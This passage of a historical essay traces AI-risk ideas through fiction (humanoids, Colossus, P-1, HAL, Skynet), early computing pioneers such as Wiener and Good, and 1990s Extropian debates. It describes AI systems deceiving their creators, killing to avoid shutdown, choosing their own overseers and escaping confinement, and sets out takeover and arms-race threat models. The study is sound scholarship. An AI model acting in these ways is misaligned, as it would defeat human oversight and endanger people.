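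The humanoids do work out for themselves that they need energy to serve people. In Underhill's garage apartment, Sledge builds a weapon to destroy the central brain by setting off a fusion reaction in the seas of its planet. The weapon fails because the humanoids have known about it all along and have already shielded the brain. They let Sledge finish because they were running short of fuel, and fusion will give them unlimited power. Now, one of them explains, "we can serve men forever", on every world of every star.

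Williamson says that the humanoid's voice held "no malice or anger" as it told Sledge this. The plot needs neither, because the directive and some facts about the world explain everything the humanoids do. Making the humanoids kinder would not help, since a humanoid more devoted to its directive would take away more. Punishing them or pleading with them would not help either, because they have no grievance to settle.

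The humanoids operate on Sledge too, and afterwards he cheerfully denies having invented them. Underhill sees the bandages and tells the humanoid driving him home that he is perfectly happy, so that it won't operate on him. Nobody in Two Rivers has died, but humanity has lost control for good. This is a stronger case of Bostrom's "permanent, drastic loss" than Butler's comfortable servitude, because the humanoids remove even the wish to escape.

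Williamson therefore links the capability, goal, power and outcome claims, and his story comes closer to the full argument than anything Butler or Čapek wrote. The speed claim is weak because the humanoids take decades to spread, even though they have enlarged their own brain and sharpened their senses. The stakes claim is missing, since nobody weighs the loss of the future against anything else.

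The plot also depends on a very careless inventor. Sledge makes the directive unchangeable before testing it on anyone, stays in his tower for years, and checks the results only after a man has tried to kill him. A critic could fairly object that real engineers would start with one town. The story shows how a well-meant goal can lead to disaster, but not how often it would.

### An arms race and a runaway program

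In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a computer takes charge of American defence. Once it is running, "no human being can touch Colossus" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1967), and nobody can turn it off. The government designs it this way because a defence system that an enemy agent could switch off would be little use. It makes this choice before there is any sign that the computer has a mind of its own.

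According to Hachette's synopsis of *Colossus*, the President gives the computer control of the nation's missiles and announces that peace is now certain. The Soviet Union promptly reveals a similar machine, Guardian. When Colossus asks to communicate with Guardian, Colossus's designer, Charles Forbin, is alarmed that it can ask for anything at all. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Jones, D F* recounts that the computers exchange information, and Colossus becomes conscious and tries to take over the world.

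Muehlhauser describes this as an arms race "to develop superintelligent computers", one of which improves itself enough to take control of the planet. That is only partly right, because the two rival governments want automatic defence, and the computer's intelligence takes Forbin by surprise. In Hachette's account, Colossus learns to think independently and processes data more than a hundred times faster than expected, but that doesn't necessarily mean it redesigns itself. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction groups it with other fictional computers that become conscious once they are complex enough, which is a much vaguer mechanism than the one in Campbell's story.

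A better argument about arms races appeared the same year in a non-fiction work by Cade, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length. Cade argues that a nation that builds a superhuman machine will want its advice on policy. Withholding information makes the advice worse, but if the nation withholds nothing, the machine in effect governs. Nations that refuse such rule will fall under the power of those that accept it. Each country may therefore hand over control unwillingly, even if no machine becomes conscious or hostile. Muehlhauser says that Cade "argued the same thing" as Jones, but Cade gives a general reason to expect this outcome, while Jones describes a single case.

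Muehlhauser credits Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) with three ideas: an AI that improves itself and secretly spreads through computer networks, convergent instrumental goals, and the treacherous turn. The book certainly depicts this secret spreading. P-1, a program that breaks into computers, takes over 114 systems on its first day and survives its creator's attempts to destroy it, according to Kirkus Reviews (1977). A few years later it controls almost every computer in the United States.

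The instrumental goals are more doubtful. Gregory Burgess, a student, writes the program to break into one computer after another, learn from its failures and avoid detection. Once P-1 can talk, it tells him that seeking resources and hiding were enough like hunger and fear to grow into a mind. So Burgess gave it those drives himself, whereas in a true example of the power claim they would appear in a program built for something else, such as payroll. Ryan comes closer later, when P-1 realises that power cuts and people could kill it and looks for a secure military site with its own electricity supply, but it is still acting on a survival instinct it already had.

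In a treacherous turn, a machine behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win. In *The Adolescence of P-1*, P-1 stops responding when Burgess tries to shut it down, and he thinks it is dead. This deception is a good reason to include the book in a history of the idea, but the turn itself is harder to find. P-1 is dangerous and somewhat sentimental, but it is not waiting for a chance to overthrow humanity. At its most powerful, it contacts Burgess, pays for his research and agrees to guard a military computer centre. It does murder an investigator, by falsifying what a flight controller sees on a screen. But when soldiers attack the centre, it agrees to let them in to save lives, and it blows up the building only after they have killed Burgess.

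### HAL and Skynet

The killer computers that most people remember come from films. Franklin describes HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), as driven psychotic by a conflict between logic and "a programmed lie". On that account HAL is an example of bad instructions, though Arthur C. Clarke's books make this explanation clearer than the film does. In the film, HAL learns by reading two astronauts' lips that they may disconnect him. He kills four of the five people on board and tells the survivor that the mission is too important to let him endanger it. HAL understands that he can't complete the mission if someone turns him off. This is the power claim again, though the danger is confined to one ship and the survivor disconnects him.

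*The Terminator* (1984) gives less of a reason. A soldier from the future explains in a few lines that Skynet, a defence computer that people trusted to run everything, became intelligent, decided that all humans were a threat and started a nuclear war. The 1991 sequel adds that its operators had tried to shut it down. Skynet therefore acts in self-defence, but neither film gives it a goal that it must survive to achieve. Because Skynet is simply an enemy, a viewer might conclude that a computer without hatred or consciousness would be safe, though Williamson's humanoids suggest otherwise.

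Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" has even less of the argument. American, Russian and Chinese war computers merge, kill nearly everyone and keep five people alive to torture forever. The plot depends on the merged computer's hatred of people, whereas Williamson's would work just as well without any feelings.

In the comments on Muehlhauser's timeline, a reader suggested adding *The Terminator*, because it is what most people think of when they hear about AI risk. Muehlhauser asked what important new idea it had contributed. The reader couldn't name one, but said the film mattered because it had brought old ideas to a wider public. Another reader complained that the timeline was cherry-picked because it left out the sceptics.

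Muehlhauser replied that he would welcome criticism from before 1993 if anyone could find it. But his choice of stories was selective too, because he was looking for the first appearance of ideas he already thought important and had no reason to include a plot in which a powerful machine behaves differently. His list omits Leinster's Joe, a machine that causes chaos and then tells a repairman where to find it.

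## What did the founders of computing and cybernetics add?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) found it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom mentioned what would happen once machines could design better machines. Few did, but they included some designers of the first computers. Most of them gave the subject a page or less, in a talk or paper about something else. Unlike the novelists, they described what they expected real machines to do, and they had some idea of how such machines would work.

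### Turing and von Neumann

Alan Turing worked out the basic principles of computation before the Second World War, then broke German codes with Good at Bletchley Park. According to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the two used to talk there about intelligent machines. In a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing described how machines might learn and improve. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he said that machines able to think would soon leave "our feeble powers" behind, so people should expect them, sooner or later, "to take control".

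There is a gap in the argument at "therefore", because Turing did not say what the machines would want or why outthinking us would lead to governing us. Better thinking does not always bring political power, as mathematicians outthink government ministers without replacing them.

*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark from 1951, in which Turing imagined keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". He thought that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He called this a danger that could give us anxiety, although the harm he described was to our pride.

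John von Neumann, whose work shaped the design of most early computers, came to the subject by studying machines that build machines. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he argued that machines above a certain level of complexity can reproduce themselves or "even construct higher entities". One would expect a machine to be more complicated than anything it builds, as a car factory is more complicated than a car, because it needs both a plan of its product and the tools to carry out the plan. Von Neumann argued that this is true only below that level, where each generation of machines would be simpler than the last and the line would soon die out.

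His solution separates the plan from the builder. The builder is a machine that can build anything for which it has a written description, and can also copy descriptions. If it has a description of itself, it will build a second machine and give that machine a copy. If someone changes the description, the offspring will differ from its parent, perhaps for the better, and will pass the change on.

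In lectures the following year, von Neumann said that above the critical size this process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others "of higher potentialities than itself". Muehlhauser thinks this came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. But von Neumann was asking what is possible, not how soon it would happen. Exceeding his threshold doesn't guarantee rapid improvement, since bacteria are well above it and many of their descendants are still bacteria after more than three billion years. Improvement also requires a way to select better descriptions, and an explosion requires that selection to get faster each time. The passages Muehlhauser quotes don't mention any danger.

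### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured on its dangers to a meeting of American scientists, and *Science* printed a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). The paper begins with a common reassurance that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone has put it in, so people can always step in and change what it does.

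His evidence against the first half was a checkers program at IBM. It scored each possible move by weighting factors such as the pieces it would gain or lose. It periodically reviewed its past games and changed the weights to fit the ones it had won. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener argued that when a machine acts faster than people can understand it, its owner may have a working off switch and still not know when to use it. He compared the owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel where his legs are. If a bottle factory is run to maximize output, its owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

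Nothing in that factory is intelligent. Wiener thought that the brain would remain better than any machine at some level for a long time, so his warning hardly depends on the capability claim. It depends instead on a fast machine with a slightly wrong purpose. Wiener retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. He concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is what we really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

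In his gravest example, a machine learns when to press the button in a nuclear war. It would have to practise on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points but lose everything else, including "national survival". This is close to the modern form of the goal claim. It also explains why the mistake would happen, since the programmers train the machine on a substitute only because they cannot train it on the real thing.

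Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, published a rebuttal in *Science* in September 1960. In the extracts on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine is a genie or has a will. He wrote that only what has been put into a machine comes out, except when it malfunctions. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from those by following the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

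Wiener compared an intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up running the affairs of his duller Roman master, arguing that nobody can be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. Samuel's denial that machines have a will is a good answer to this part of Wiener's article, because a slave has wishes of his own before anyone gives him an order.

The bottle factory and the war machine can go wrong without a will, however, because they do what their programmers specified and the mistake is in the specification. If the machine works out the steps towards a goal for itself, as Samuel allowed, one of those steps may appal the programmer even though it follows from his own instructions. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) also thought that the reassurance was becoming less convincing. He described a program that compared an isosceles triangle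 with its own mirror image to prove that the base angles are equal. He said that some such proofs were better than any the programmers would have thought of.

Samuel never came to agree with Wiener. In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called the fears largely unjustified. He preferred a calmer paper from 1952, in which Wiener had said that machines endanger us only as an "embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The bottle factory fits that description very well. Samuel also expected computers to take over many tasks that people had thought only humans could do, and guessed that the latest chips would have made Wiener worry more. The two men therefore disagreed less about what machines would be able to do than about whom to blame when a machine carried out a bad instruction.

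### Good's intelligence explosion

Good stated his idea in a research lecture that IBM issued in June 1959, six months before Wiener spoke. It was about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learned to recognise simple patterns. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) said that once a machine is capable enough, people can set it to design a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would then occur, machines would deal with every problem in science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled matters. He added that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

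In a 1959 passage, I. J. Good saw that the machines' aims would matter enormously, but he wrote as if choosing them were easy. He proposed giving machines the aim of serving human beings, which is almost exactly the aim Sledge gave his humanoids in Jack Williamson's story twelve years earlier.

Barrat dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to the years after 1960, when he says IBM asked Good to assess the perceptron, but the 1959 lecture rules that out. In his notes to the 1962 chapter, Good traces the idea to a remark he published in a statistical journal in 1951, the year of Turing's broadcast.

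In his 1962 chapter, Good described how the explosion might begin. He thought the hardest step was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it about its own workings and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. If America and Russia each built such a machine, Good expected the two to hold a summit by satellite and decide to join together. He considered this a possible route to world government. He guessed 1978 as the date.

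His best-known statement of the idea is in the 1965 paper, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design machines better than itself, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would then be the last invention that people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

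Barrat observes that people who quote this passage from Good usually leave out his condition that the machine be docile. The condition is strange, because we could trust the machine's advice on controlling it only if we already had it under control. Good relied on much the same idea in 1982, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. He suggested that, since philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to settle the questions an ethical machine might have to answer, people should build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the answers.

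### Would the explosion happen?

By Good's definition, the first machine is better at design than any person, but the explosion depends on how much better the next machine will be, which the definition does not specify.

Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 50 per cent better and works 50 per cent faster. If the first design takes two years, the second takes 2 ÷ 1.5 years, or sixteen months, and the third takes less than eleven months. Each design takes two-thirds as long as the one before, so an endless series of them would take 2 × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 2 × 3 = 6 years. In theory, ability would therefore pass any given limit before the end of the sixth year.

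If the gain halves each time, from 50 per cent to 25, then 12.5, and so on, ability rises to 1.5 times its starting level, then 1.88, 2.11 and 2.24, and levels off near 2.4. The machines can keep designing successors for ever, at about ten months each, but they hardly improve after the first few generations.

Gains may also shrink more slowly, from 50 per cent to 33, 25, 20 and so on. Ability then grows without limit but does not explode, and it settles into doubling about every 2.8 years.

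| Gain from each generation to the next | Ability after ten redesigns | Time taken | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50 per cent | 58 times the start | 5.9 years | Passes every limit before year six |
| Shrinks slowly (50, 33, 25, 20 per cent …) | 6 times the start | 8.1 years | Doubles about every 2.8 years |
| Halves each time | 2.4 times the start | 10.5 years | Levels off near 2.4 times |

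Good's conclusion therefore depends on returns not shrinking, and he gave little evidence on this point. In 1962 he considered whether machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", but thought it unlikely. In a note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise, like an oversized business. He preferred to think that human brains had stopped growing because a bigger head would make us top-heavy. That suggests intelligence above the human level is possible, but not that each improvement will be as easy as the last. An editor of the volume added a caution in brackets that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

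However, the danger depends less on the explosion than Good's wording suggests. If every new machine also took six months to build, ability in the first row of the table would never reach infinity. But once design time had shrunk to almost nothing, ability would still more than double every year, which could easily be too fast for human control. In the last row, ability levels off at 2.4 times that of the first machine, which would prove Good wrong. But that ceiling wouldn't make anyone safer, because the first machine already far surpasses every human by definition.

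### The off switch, and Good's change of mind

By 1970 Good was more worried about control. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he emphasised both the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers. He argued that it was not too early to think about the consequences, even if the chance of getting such a machine soon was small, because they would be so enormous, "good or bad".

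Good also explained why people might be unable to switch the machine off, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. People will ask the machine for advice, including about its own staff. It could recommend who should operate it, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that we must keep an eye on the "motivation" of machines, as we do with politicians.

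Turing had thought that turning off the power might at least keep machines subordinate. In Good's version the off switch works, but the machine has chosen the people who control the switch. Most of its early steps are ordinary good advice, and no single step would alarm a board of directors. But Good assumed that the machine would want to stay on, and he did not explain why a machine built to forecast the weather, for example, would care.

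Good had given up hope by 1998, when he wrote a short third-person biography of himself to accompany an award from a computing society. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but Barrat later obtained a copy from Good's former assistant. Good's 1965 paper had opened with the claim that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought that "we are lemmings" and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

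He blamed rivalry between countries, which in 1962 he had expected the machines to overcome. He did not mention the goal claim. The note is too short to show whether he had a new argument or just a darker view of politics. It stayed among his papers until after his death, so it can't have had much influence on anyone in the 1990s.

Marvin Minsky, who helped found artificial intelligence, took up the question of motivation in 1984, in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*. According to pedrochaves's summary, he worried that we may find it hard to make AI do what we want because we have difficulty expressing our true desires. Wiener had mostly described people who knew what they wanted but failed to convey it to the machine, such as the bottle factory owner, who wanted a profit and could have said so. If Minsky was right, a more careful programmer would not always help, because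 the people giving the instructions may be unable to say what they want.

### Why no research field followed

Good hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, but they had not, although the danger had been raised publicly. Turing had spoken about it on national radio, and Wiener had written about it in one of the world's leading scientific journals. Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (October 1964), a long feature in the business magazine *Fortune*, opened with the ancient fear that devices of our own making "might overwhelm and even destroy man himself".

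One explanation is that people who worried about computers were worrying about jobs. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes automation as a popular topic among the press, social scientists and policymakers at mid-century. The chapter after Good's in the 1962 book, by the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, is about automation and especially unemployment. Selfridge suggested paying the unemployed so well that people would give up half their wages to have a job. Concern about jobs helps explain what economists and ministers were doing, but it doesn't explain why computer scientists didn't take up the problem of controlling machines, since that would have been their work anyway.

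The experts were divided. Some surely agreed with Samuel that the whole idea was a muddle, but Minsky, who was just as eminent, did not think machines would stop short of human intelligence. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes a passage in which he dismissed the idea that they might approach it "and then stop". He left open whether we could keep control of them.

The weakness of the machines is a simpler explanation for why no field formed, but it is not enough on its own. Wiener's best example of a machine escaping its maker's control was a program that won at checkers. There was no ultraintelligent machine on which to test a safeguard, and 1978 passed without one. That was probably reason enough for a young engineer to choose another career. But Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute began work in 2000, when machines were still nowhere near meeting Good's definition of ultraintelligence.

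It also mattered that nobody made the subject their main work. Turing died in 1954, von Neumann in 1957 and Wiener in 1964. Good lived until 2009, but he was a professor of statistics. He was mostly hopeful in the 1960s, and for much of the decade he urged people to build the machine quickly. He proposed an association in 1970, but in a journal of environmental studies, where few people who built computers were likely to see it. The subject attracted no one in the ordinary course of a career because the machines were so weak. It needed someone willing to work on it without waiting for them to improve, and no such person appeared before the 1980s.

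### The claims by the mid-1980s

Good supplied the explanation for the capability claim that Butler and Eliot had left out. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn by reward and punishment, as he thought children do. Today's leading systems are large neural networks that developers train partly in that way. Good also stated the speed claim in full and argued for it, but his argument depends on an assumption about returns that he never defended.

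Wiener contributed the goal claim and a reason to expect the mistake, and Minsky added that we may not be able to say what we want. The outcome claim appears in Good's 1959 lecture, where extermination is one of two possible results. Turing expected only a loss of control, and Wiener's worst case was a war.

The power claim, that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to protect itself, was still incomplete. Good described in detail how a machine might protect itself, but he did not argue that almost any goal would give it a reason to. Asimov's Machines and HAL did have reasons, though each story covers only one goal.

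Good also came near the stakes claim, but as an argument for building the machine. In 1965 he tried to estimate the monetary value of an ultraintelligent machine. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the world, so Good used the "keynes" as his unit. He thought that a machine that gave humanity a good chance of "surviving indefinitely" might be worth a million keynes, although he warned that the value might instead be negative. On those figures, it would be worth spending £100 million for a one in a billion chance of success. Later writers would use the same kind of calculation, with a tiny probability and an enormous future, as a reason to fear the machine.

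He did not use it to measure how much would be lost if humans went extinct. In 1970, in another passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he imagined a society of machines that carried on after people had died out, busy and complex but perhaps without consciousness, much as George Eliot had. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero, and preferred it to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery. Under the stakes claim, the loss would also include all the good lives that people might otherwise have lived.

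## What did the futurists of the 1980s and 1990s believe about dangerous AI?

Good had hoped for an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. The first people to argue regularly with one another about those dangers were enthusiasts. Most of them wanted the machine to arrive soon, and many saw it as their best chance of never dying, although several thought it might kill everyone.

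### Drexler's and Moravec's books

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described nanotechnology, by which he meant machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom. Since these machines could also copy themselves, a handful could soon become trillions. Drexler hoped they would repair ageing cells and make most goods very cheap. He also warned they might get loose and copy themselves until they had consumed every living thing, a disaster known as "grey goo".

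Nanotechnology removed an obstacle from the older arguments about AI. In Good's 1970 account, the machine needed people to carry out its advice, so it had to choose its staff carefully. A machine that controlled Drexler's molecular builders could make whatever it designed. Vinge (1993) reports in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that Drexler expected superhuman intelligence fairly soon and considered it a threat, but thought people could use it safely if they confined it or built rules into it. Vinge also cites Drexler's darker remark that governments with nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens. That danger exists even if the machines work perfectly, because a government that gets its soldiers and wealth from machines has less reason to look after its people.

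In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined an operation that futurists call uploading. A robot surgeon opens a conscious patient's skull, measures a thin layer of brain cells and writes a program that imitates them. The patient presses a button to switch between the cells and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the cells and starts on the next layer. By the end, the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer.

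Moravec did not think uploading would keep humans in charge. He argued that even kindly robots would threaten our existence, because they would compete for our place in the world and be better at filling it. He accepted this because he regarded the robots as humanity's children, who would inherit its knowledge and carry on without it. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* credits him with the argument that we may need to rush towards AI despite the threat, so that it can protect us from other threats. Moravec reasoned that a virus or an asteroid will eventually destroy a civilisation that stands still, while one that grows fast enough has some chance of lasting for ever. This argument will persuade only someone who counts the robots' survival as a form of ours, since he expected the robots to replace us.

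### What the Extropians wanted

In 1988 the philosopher Max More and a colleague who called himself Tom Morrow launched a magazine. Deku-shrub, a transhumanist who has pieced together most of the early issues, gives its original title as *Extropy: Vaccine For Future Shock*. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. An Extropy Institute followed, and an email list opened in 1991. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a later admirer's account, describes the group as "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians" and counts Bostrom, Drexler and Yudkowsky among its prominent members.

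They wanted to stop ageing, upload their minds and settle space, and they did not want a government telling them how. Someone on the list asked another member whether he would want to live on through an algorithm he had invented for the machines that replaced humanity. More (1996) also answered, saying he was "vastly more interested in *me* living on". He and Moravec disagreed sharply on this point. Eric Watt Forste (1996) brought free-market thinking even to the question of how to make a superintelligence moral, recommending study of the later works of the economist Friedrich Hayek.

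The magazine also printed less cheerful forecasts. In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994), who later became an economics professor, asked what would happen to the economy if people learned to upload minds before they could build an AI. Copying a skilled worker would then be fast and cheap, so the number of workers would soar and wages would fall. Evolution would favour uploads that valued life even when it was hard or short. Hanson thought total wealth would still rise.

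AI mattered to the Extropians because it might deliver everything else they wanted. A machine that outdid the best scientists could work out how to halt ageing and build Drexler's assemblers. This gave members a personal reason to hurry, because a forty-year-old who hoped to live for ever needed the research to succeed within a few decades. Every year of delay also meant more people would die too early to benefit.

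### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. The villain of his novella *True Names* (1981) turns out to be a government security program that its makers left running by mistake and that slowly grew more powerful. In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), researchers follow the instructions in an ancient archive and wake a superintelligence, which then conquers civilisations.

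In March 1993 Vinge made the case as non-fiction, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". To avoid the vagueness of earlier forecasts, he added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge described four routes to the singularity. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single mind. People might become so closely connected to computers that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge's singularity therefore does not require AI, although he thought the first three routes depended largely on better computer hardware.

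Vinge argued that progress would accelerate because intelligence can test ideas faster than evolution can. Evolution tests a new design by letting animals live or die, while people can run the test in their heads, thousands of times faster. He thought a mind that ran such tests much faster again would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals, and could create something more intelligent still. Vinge credited Good with this idea, but complained that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He wrote that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits.

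Vinge argued that Drexler's plan to confine the machine would fail. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. If a master took one minute to read a message, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan the next one. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. The prisoner in this example is just a human who thinks fast, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity." He expected strong superhumanity to differ from us as we differ from dogs, since a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

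The other way to confine a machine is to build rules into it, like Asimov's laws. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than one without them, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version. He dismissed bans for the same reason, arguing that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first.

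Vinge's argument from competition is stronger than his argument about the house, because it applies whatever the machine is like. The argument about the house holds only if the machine wants to get out. A human prisoner would, but Samuel had replied to Wiener in 1960 that a machine has no wishes of its own, and Vinge offers only analogies with people and animals. He states the claims about capability and speed in full but says little about why the new minds would have goals that conflict with ours.

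Vinge wrote that the "physical extinction of the human race is one possibility", and perhaps not the most frightening. He drew an analogy with the many ways people treat animals and suggested that superhuman minds might find uses for minds at our level, such as building them into devices that only process signals. He had hoped to show that improving people would be safer than building AI, but he gave that up while writing. He argued that humans carry "a kernel based on fang and talon" from millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind that engineers made from scratch might be kinder.

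Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If a single brain cell does far more computing than most people assumed, the computers of 1993 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Hardware would then stop improving in the early 2000s, because the design work would be too complex to automate. In September 1998 Hanson organised a two-week discussion of Vinge's ideas on the Extropians' list and raised the further difficulty that computers had become vastly faster over the century without much increase in the rate of economic progress. Vinge, who took part, ranked the possible futures by likelihood. His second most likely was one with no singularity, because people never learn to manage complicated software.

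### How much of the mailing list survives

The list is the best evidence of what the Extropians thought, but the record is incomplete. According to Muehlhauser, the discussions before 1998 were private by agreement among subscribers, and nobody could publish the early years without permission from everyone involved. But public mirrors hold many posts from 1996 and 1997, including some about AI. Harvey Newstrom, an early member, wrote in June 1999 that the list had once been open only to paying members, that its rules forbade them to forward posts, and that nobody had archived the first years. In reply, Yudkowsky (1999) compared the loss to that of the Library of Alexandria.

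*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* covers about 130,000 surviving messages by some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. But a member might have set out the complete argument in 1992, and historians would have no way of knowing. Anyone who searches that many messages for talk of extinction will also find some, so the exchanges that follow are evidence that members argued about the danger, but not of how much time they spent on it.

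### Could the police deal with it? August and September 1996

On 25 August 1996 a member, David Musick, wrote that machines would eventually replace current forms of life, and that he was inclined to think this "a good thing". Peter Voss (1996) replied in *Controlling AI*, "I'll die trying!" Voss valued AI only because it might expand his own life and the lives of people dear to him. He wanted breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology before machines outsmarted us, so that people would understand their own purposes well enough to build an AI that shared them.

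Others doubted this was possible. Anders Sandberg (1996), a Swedish member, thought it would be very hard to give an AI preassigned goals, because a sufficiently flexible one would probably change them. He preferred to start AI as an extension of human minds, which would make us like the brainstem, an old part of the brain that the newer parts still need. Another member, in *controlling AI* (1996), suggested designing machines to love people and did not expect to mind being their pet. Butler had joked about a similar future in 1863.

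More (1996) argued that an AI living in computer networks might lack good robot bodies and still need people for physical work, but could extort a great deal by threatening systems on which everyone relied. He therefore wanted researchers to pay attention to the values and motivations they built into AIs. Hanson (1996) thought this gave too much weight to values. He observed that the United States is usually at peace with Mexico, and that this has little to do with how much Americans care about the lives of Mexicans. He pointed instead to deterrence between nations, laws that deter criminals, and people's dependence on one another. He saw little to fear from AIs that owned property and had a place in society, provided nobody enslaved them. Hanson added on 30 August that in the worst case "we would hunt it down and kill it".

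Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, took up the point on 3 September in *Thinking about the future* (1996). He agreed that people could switch off a moderately clever machine in a laboratory. But he thought a machine a million times faster than a brain might steer a whole society through suggestions that each seemed reasonable, while appearing decent itself. If only one such machine existed and it was malicious, he thought it could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

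Three replies came the same day. Hanson granted that one hostile AI far ahead of the rest of the world would have us at its mercy, but expected AIs to be close enough in ability to police each other. Dan Clemmensen (1996) thought Bostrom too optimistic. He argued that a machine could use each gain in intelligence to make further gains, so its advance would take weeks rather than decades. Even without malice, he wrote, it was "likely to destroy humanity as a side effect" unless it had the active preservation of humanity as a goal. Forste, the most hopeful of the three, expected a superintelligence to have many projects, most of which would go better with human cooperation. Forste thought these would outweigh any taste for destruction, much as a desire for money or sex usually restrains human violence.

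Bostrom answered Hanson the next day. He argued that if an AI's self-improvement was a runaway process, the contest would be over before anyone else knew it had begun. If progress was slower, later AIs would be built using the first one's discoveries, and they might inherit its values and side with it. He also listed ways the first AI might become bad. Its makers might program it wrongly, or they might be bad people. Or sufficiently intelligent beings might discover that getting rid of humans really was for the best, in which case, he added in brackets, perhaps we should let it happen.

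Hanson and Bostrom disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve. Suppose the second-best AI is a month behind the best. If ability doubles every year, the leader is only 6 per cent ahead, and several rivals together could probably restrain it. If ability doubles every day, the leader is about a billion times more capable. Hanson's police force would work only in the first case, and nobody on the list had much evidence about which case to expect.

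Forste's reply works well against a machine that hates people, but less well against Clemmensen's indifferent machine, which would benefit from cooperating with us only while we were useful. Musick had welcomed our replacement in August, but by November he had begun to worry about this problem. He wrote in *Transforming Ourselves* that more advanced beings might destroy humans for their matter and energy, and added: "Someone please convince me that my reasoning is incorrect."

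### The young Yudkowsky's reasons for speed

Yudkowsky (1996) was 17 when he announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity* on 18 November 1996. It offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He was confident that beings so much more intelligent than us would also be more ethical.

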